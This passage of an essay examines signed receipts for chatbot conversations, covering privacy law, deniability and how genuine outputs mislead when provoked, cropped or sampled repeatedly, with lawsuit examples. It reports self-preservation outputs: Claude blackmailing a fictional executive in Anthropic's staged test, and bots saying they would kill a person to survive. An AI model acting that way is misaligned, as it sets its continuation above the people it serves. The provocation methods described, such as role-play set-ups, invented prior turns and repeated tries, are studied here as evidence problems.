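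A chatbot's developer could use the same method, franking, to recognise its model's words in a complaint even after deleting the chat. This would help someone the model had falsely accused, if the person who received the accusation passed on the text and the key. But franking would be weak evidence against the developer, because a judge who ordered the developer to run the check would have to trust the answer or send an expert to watch.

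Either kind of user-held receipt can support selective disclosure. The server hashes each message with a different random secret, puts the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root. In a conversation of 16 messages, the user can reveal one, along with its secret and four hashes, and keep the other 15 private. Someone who complains about a chatbot's advice on a refund doesn't have to show the judge earlier messages about their divorce. The other side may object that the hidden messages change the meaning of the revealed one, and a court could order the user to reveal them too.

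| Design | Who can verify | Who can deny | Could a court compel proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipt held only by the user | Anyone who has the receipt and the text | The user can deny having typed the question | Yes, from the user |
| Old keys published later | Anyone, until the developer publishes the key | Everyone, after that | Only through other records |
| Designated-verifier signature | The chosen verifier | The developer, to everyone else | Yes, if the verifier is a tribunal or someone it trusts |
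| Undeniable signature | Anyone the developer agrees to answer | The developer can stay silent but can't falsely deny | Yes, from the developer |
| Message franking | The company that holds the secret key | Everyone, to outsiders | Yes, but the judge must trust the company's check |
| Selective disclosure | Anyone who sees the revealed part | Nobody, for the revealed part | Yes, including the hidden part |

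### The right to erasure

European law limits such records. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require a company to erase personal data that it no longer needs, or that it holds solely on the basis of consent they have withdrawn. The company can keep data it needs for legal claims that somebody has made or can reasonably expect, but this exception would hardly justify storing every conversation forever in case one matters.

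Another exception covers legal obligations, but only those in EU or member state law, so an American court order does not qualify by itself. *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued the 2025 preservation order conflicted with the GDPR, although the article confuses that order with the later sample.

A conversation may also contain the personal data of two people who have opposing interests in whether it is kept. Suppose a user asks about Jane Doe, the model falsely answers that she has a fraud conviction, and the user then asks the developer to delete the chat. Doe may need it as evidence. Article 18 of the GDPR lets her ask the developer to keep data about her that it would otherwise delete, if she needs it for a legal claim. She can also request a copy under Article 15, although the developer may have to hide the user's identity. Both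 rights are useful only if she learns of the accusation before the chat is deleted.

Personal data is hard to erase from an append-only log because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, addressed a similar problem in its 2025 guidelines on blockchains, advising companies to keep personal data off them. A developer could follow that advice by storing the text and a random secret outside the log and logging only a hash of the two combined. If someone requested erasure, the developer would delete the text and the secret. The log would stay consistent, and nobody could test guesses at the text against the remaining hash without the secret. A user who had kept a copy of both could still prove what the model had answered.

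It is debatable whether such a leftover hash is still personal data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data with the names replaced may be personal for a company that can reverse the replacement but not for a recipient that can't. By that reasoning, a hash that nobody can connect to a person should fall outside the law, but a log that also recorded the account number and the time would not. The design would also have helped in the OpenAI case, because the publishers could have seen how many chats the company had deleted, and when, without anyone keeping the chats.

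### The case for deniable conversation

Some people would go further and argue that developers should not sign private conversations at all. A conversation is deniable if no participant can prove to outsiders what anyone said in it. Most talk has always been deniable. If a friend repeats what you told them in a kitchen, you can dispute it, and listeners have to decide whom to believe. In 2004, Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer tried to make online chat deniable too with a system called Off-the-Record Messaging, and Signal's encryption builds on their work.

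People arguably need deniability more with a chatbot than with a friend. They use it to think, which includes trying out opinions they don't hold, writing dialogue for fictional murderers and asking what would happen if they left their husband. A signature can prove what they typed but doesn't show why. It also makes stolen chats more valuable to thieves, as Specter and colleagues argue about email. Exposure is permanent, while the signature is useful in court only until the time limit for suing runs out. People with the most to fear from exposure, such as a gay teenager in a hostile family, might stop asking questions. The friends, patients and spouses whose secrets appear in users' questions also never had a choice about whether the chats were signed.

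The usual reply is that users can choose not to disclose. If the developer issues a receipt only on request, or the user can delete it, anyone who wants an unprovable conversation can have one. Deniability also achieves less in practice than in theory. In *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (2025), Daniel Collins, Simone Colombo and Loïs Huguenin-Dumittan examined 140 Swiss court cases that used chat messages as evidence and found none that had considered deniability. Judges look at the phone, the other party's copy and the surrounding facts. In the cases of Heppner and Character.AI's users, the damage likewise came, or would come, from readable records that nobody had signed.

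The reply is good but incomplete. Heppner didn't choose to disclose anything, and neither does the victim of a theft. A jealous partner or suspicious employer who knows that receipts exist can also pressure someone to show them, and a person who has none, or refuses, will look guilty. The Swiss cases also come from a time when convincing fakes took some effort. As forging a chat becomes trivial, "that's a fake" becomes a more believable answer, so people lose more when a signature rules it out.

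Undeniable signatures would solve much of this problem, since the jealous partner couldn't verify anything but a court still could. Without them, signing should probably depend on the kind of conversation. An airline's chatbot could sign every answer about fares automatically, because the customer's question reveals little and a dispute about money is quite likely. A general assistant that people also use for medical advice or as a diary should sign only when the user asks, and the developer should accept that request for as long as the user keeps the chat. Users who saw no reason to want a signature at the time could then still get one if the answer later harmed them.

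## How a genuine record can mislead

If users decide when to request a receipt and which messages to reveal, some will pick whatever makes the developer look worst. A valid signature proves that a model produced certain words, but the user may have worked hard to get them or left out the messages that explain them.

In March 2026 Katie Miller, a podcaster who had worked for Elon Musk's companies, posted screenshots in which Claude wrote that it would kill her. According to NDTV (2026), she had asked what it would do if it wanted a physical body and she stood in the way. Claude answered, "logically, I probably would", and when she demanded a yes or no with no explanation, it answered "Yes." Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok, reposted the exchange with the word "Troubling".

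Miller's question in the screenshots began "So I'll ask you again", so she had evidently asked before, but the published exchange left out Claude's earlier answer. Claude might have refused at first, and Miller might have told it to reason like a machine that cares only about its goal, which would fit its remark "If I'm truly rational and goal-oriented". Miller also had a financial interest. The Daily Beast's *Katie Miller's Bombshell Million-Dollar Secret Exposed* reports a Washington Post finding that she held more than $1 million of stock in Grok's maker without disclosing it, and had posted negatively about Anthropic 64 times. She replied that nobody paid her to post. Her stake doesn't make the screenshots fake, and nobody seems to have shown that they were. A receipt for the last answer would have proved that Claude wrote "Yes", but readers also needed to see the start of the conversation.

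### Provoked and cropped outputs

Provoking a model isn't always dishonest, and developers do it themselves. Anthropic staged a scenario in which Claude could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. A member of its alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The output alone would have misled readers, but Anthropic published the set-up with it, so they could judge how contrived the scenario was.

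The simplest way to get a damaging output is to tell the model to repeat an accusation word for word. A user can also have the model play a character, such as a villain in a novel, and present the villain's opinions as the model's. The context that explains an output may come much earlier in the conversation. Supercar Blondie's *An AI assistant said it would wipe out humanity to survive* reports that Mark Vos, a cybersecurity expert, spent more than 15 hours testing a bot that ran on Claude. During that time, the bot said it would kill a human to preserve itself, after first giving a different answer.

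Other influences never appear on the screen. A deployer's system prompt may have told the model what to answer, and anyone with API access can act as a deployer and write one. API users can also alter or invent the model's earlier answers, because a model normally keeps no memory between requests and the user's software usually sends it the whole conversation each time. If that conversation shows the model already accusing Jane Doe, the model may well do so again. An AEX receipt that covered the whole request would include the invented accusation, but it would prove only that somebody submitted it, not that the model wrote it.

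Users can also show only part of an ordinary conversation. Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* mentions that editing an earlier message to Claude creates a new branch from that point. One conversation can therefore have several endings.

| What the user did | What a receipt must cover to expose it | Does this disclose more of the user's text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked the model to repeat words | The request behind the answer | Yes, that request |
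| Set up a role-play | Every message from the start, and any custom instructions | Yes, possibly the whole conversation |
| Used hidden instructions | The system prompt | Only if the user wrote the prompt |
| Invented earlier answers | The developer's signature on each earlier answer | No, hashes are enough |
| Asked many times | The number of attempts | No, but it reveals what else the user did |
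| Cropped the conversation | Each message's position, the total number and the branch | No, only the numbers |

The role-play is the hardest to expose without invading the user's privacy. Selective disclosure is a reasonable compromise, as long as the receipt covers the whole conversation and shows where messages were left out. Readers of Miller's post would then have seen how many messages were missing.

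Invented answers are easier to catch. The user's software could send each earlier answer back with its signature, and the server could note in the new receipt which answers it had signed. Google and Anthropic already check signatures on their models' reasoning in a similar way.

### Asking until a bad answer appears

Suppose a model falsely answers that Jane Doe has a fraud conviction once in every 1,000 tries, and that each try is independent. Someone who asks 3,000 times will get at least one false answer with probability

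1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

and can expect about three. If each answer is 300 tokens long and the developer charges $15 per million tokens of output, the answers cost about $14. The user keeps one receipt and throws away the other 2,999. Nothing in it shows whether the model gives this answer once in 1,000 tries or every time.

A genuine record can mislead even if nobody intends it to. If a model gives a false answer once in 1,000 times and 3,000 people each ask once, at least one of them will probably get the false answer, and that person will be the one who complains. The complaint is still fair, because a rare fault can do a lot of damage. If a million people a year ask about the dose of a common medicine, that error rate means about 1,000 of them are told the wrong dose. But hardly anyone asks about Jane Doe, so the same error rate might never affect anybody except the person who was looking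 for a false answer.

In *What Claude saw below*, Pollak describes a glitch in which an unfinished prompt got a dull answer on the first try and a bizarre one on the second. Some users' outputs resembled leaked private data or Anthropic's internal correspondence, and a popular theory was that they were real leaks. Pollak thought this "vanishingly unlikely". A receipt for one of these outputs would have proved only that Claude wrote it, but many readers would have taken it as proof that the contents were real.

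In 2024, OpenAI similarly alleged that the New York Times had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models* quotes OpenAI's further claim that the newspaper had fed in parts of the same articles. If so, the outputs were genuine but weak evidence of what ordinary users received.

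A developer could print on each receipt how often the account had sent the same request, but a user could get around this by rewording the question or opening a second account. A random sample from the provider's log is better evidence. If an expert draws 3,000 ordinary answers about Doe and none is false, the true rate of false answers is probably below one in 1,000, since a higher rate would produce at least one false answer in such a sample at least about 95 per cent of the time.

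Courts have begun to order such samples. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics that Claude learned from and sometimes reproduced. In *Judge Van Keulen discovery order Mar 25 2025*, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen required a statistically significant sample of Claude's records that "must not separate outputs from their prompts". Anthropic proposed a million records. In the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers objected that a million was too few to measure rare events and that Anthropic was assuming the same prevalence rate, 0.006 per cent, for everything. At that rate, a million records would contain about 60 relevant ones, with a margin of error of about 25 per cent either way. The order in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic* (2025) set the sample at five million records, which would contain about 300 relevant ones and reduce the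 margin to about 11 per cent.

Outsiders might also get such figures without a lawsuit. Anthropic has let outside partners study Claude's conversation data using research questions first tested on a public collection of chats. Its staff helped the partners set up their questions and checked the proposals for legal risk. They say they did not steer the research towards flattering results. A claimant's question would be a legal risk by definition, so an independent body would have to run that kind of search.

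### Who has to prove provocation

The publishers also ran their own tests on Claude, and Anthropic wanted to know how many had failed. Judge Van Keulen ruled in December 2025 that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic could "discover the denominator", as eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports. The publishers planned to call investigators to testify that they had used prompts "anyone could do" to get lyrics from Claude despite its safeguards. The judge thought it also mattered whether ordinary users would write such prompts. She ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt the investigators had used after the lawsuit began, including those that failed, but only the numbers for the earlier tests.

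ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) defends the ruling on the ground that getting lyrics from 1 per cent of an investigator's prompts means something quite different from getting them from every prompt. But claimants can sometimes keep their failed tests secret. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors had tested whether ChatGPT could summarise their books. A magistrate judge ordered them to produce the unsuccessful tests, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry Picking* (2024). The court later refused to compel disclosure because the lawyers' prompts reflected their legal thinking, as Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* explains. Disclosing counts without the prompts, as van Keulen required for the earlier tests, largely protects the lawyers' thinking and still shows how much testing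 they needed to get their results.

The outcome of a lawsuit can also depend on whether the model's outputs were provoked. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over generated images that carried Getty's watermark, its evidence included experiments that its lawyers had helped to design. Mishcon de Reya reports that Stability called these "wilful contrivance", and Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) notes that experts for both sides agreed the experiments probably overstated how common the watermarks were. Getty had no evidence that real British users had produced such images with later versions of the model, so it won only on older ones (Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*). But the court rejected the argument that users alone controlled the outputs, because Stability had chosen the training data (Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

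A Munich court took a similar view in November 2025, in a lawsuit the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over nine songs. The court accepted that control can pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but not to one who just asks for a song's chorus (Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). Anthropic argues in the publishers' case that whoever writes the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)). The judge had not ruled on this by late October, and at a hearing around then she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

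A fair rule would make each side prove what it is best placed to know. Claimants would disclose the whole conversation and how many times they tried to get the output. A developer that alleged provocation, as Google does against Starbuck, would have to identify the message that caused the output or produce logs showing repeated attempts. If an ordinary user might have written the same message, the allegation should fail. A developer that had deleted its logs could still rely on the claimant's receipt, so developers have one reason to want complete receipts.

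### Signatures mistaken for approval

People can also use a genuine output to claim the developer's endorsement, rather than to criticize the developer. A landlord might ask a chatbot whether a lease is fair, get a yes, and tell the tenant that OpenAI has certified it. A supplement seller could present a signed diagnosis the same way, or print a chatbot's praise on the packet under the word "verified". In each case the signature correctly shows that the chatbot produced the output, but the company never examined the lease or the supplement, let alone endorsed them.

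Signed media has already had this problem. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says that advocates of C2PA, the standard for signing media files, have sometimes overstated what it does. The signatures can expose tampering with a file's history, but they can't show that the event in a picture took place, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) suggests that readers confuse whether a record is valid with whether the picture is true. In its experiment, 595 people in the US and Britain judged social media posts with and without a record of how each picture was made. The records often helped, especially when they revealed that somebody had combined several photographs. But a coloured indicator that showed only whether the record was complete and valid seemed to influence whether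 people believed the picture, and some came to disbelieve honest pictures with incomplete records. Readers of chatbot receipts might likewise trust a false answer because its signature is valid and doubt a true complaint because its receipt is missing.

People's suspicion of AI may partly offset this. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested 4,976 people in the same two countries. Labeling headlines "AI-generated" made participants rate them as less accurate, whether or not they were true, but the effect was a third as large as that of labeling them "false". Neither experiment tested signed chatbot answers, so we can't tell from them which effect would be stronger. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) adds that most such studies rely on what people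 report afterwards, which may differ from what they perceived.

Developers could reduce the confusion by writing on the receipt, "This model produced this text. Nobody at the company has checked it." The checking software should avoid green ticks and words such as "certified". Every receipt would need the statement, because a warning on some items makes people trust the others more. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that people would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of false headlines when none carried a warning, but 36.2 per cent of unmarked false headlines when others carried one.

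The wording should deny endorsement but not responsibility, because a court should decide who is responsible. It won't suit every deployer. An airline that wants customers to rely on the fares its chatbot quotes could add its own signed promise to honour them, so that customers could tell the promise from an automatic record. If a seller ignores the wording and advertises a chatbot's praise as the developer's approval, American trade mark law already lets the developer sue.

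### Disclosing the hidden instructions

A receipt that covers the system prompt also protects users from being falsely blamed for provoking the model. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to CBS News. But xAI had changed Grok's published instructions days earlier. The new version included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PolitiFact. This doesn't prove that the change caused the posts, and xAI separately blamed faulty code. But without the published prompt, outsiders would have known only the explanation that blamed users.

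In February 2025, somebody at xAI changed Grok's prompt to make Grok block results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a rogue employee. An answer signed while the change was in place would have looked like the model's ordinary judgement unless its receipt included a hash of the prompt.

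Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps in *System Prompts*. If each receipt contained the prompt's hash, anyone could check that an answer came from the published version. Deployers have better reasons for secrecy, because their prompts may contain business rules or security measures. They could still put the hash in each receipt and show the prompt itself only to a judge.

### Receipts compared with screenshots

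Receipts are useful even though people can manipulate them. Anyone who can mislead with a receipt can do so more easily with a screenshot, because they can also rewrite its text. Someone who forges a watermark can blame a developer for text its model never wrote, but even a misleading receipt contains words the model produced. Once both sides agree on what the model produced, they can argue about whether the question was fair, as the parties did in the Getty and GEMA cases.

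The objection is stronger as a point about persuasion. Many readers discount a screenshot because they know it may be fake, and a signature removes that doubt without restoring the missing context. A receipt that covers only one provocative answer could therefore mislead the public more than a screenshot would. Software that checks receipts should display "message 12 of 12, 11 hidden" at least as prominently as confirmation that the signature is valid.

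Even then, most people would see only a picture of the receipt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and most uploads remove C2PA's signed records, and anyone can draw a convincing badge on an image. If Claude had issued receipts in March 2026, Miller could still have posted only screenshots. But readers could have asked her for the receipt, which is fairer to ask of someone publicly accusing a company than of a private person whose partner wants to read their chats.
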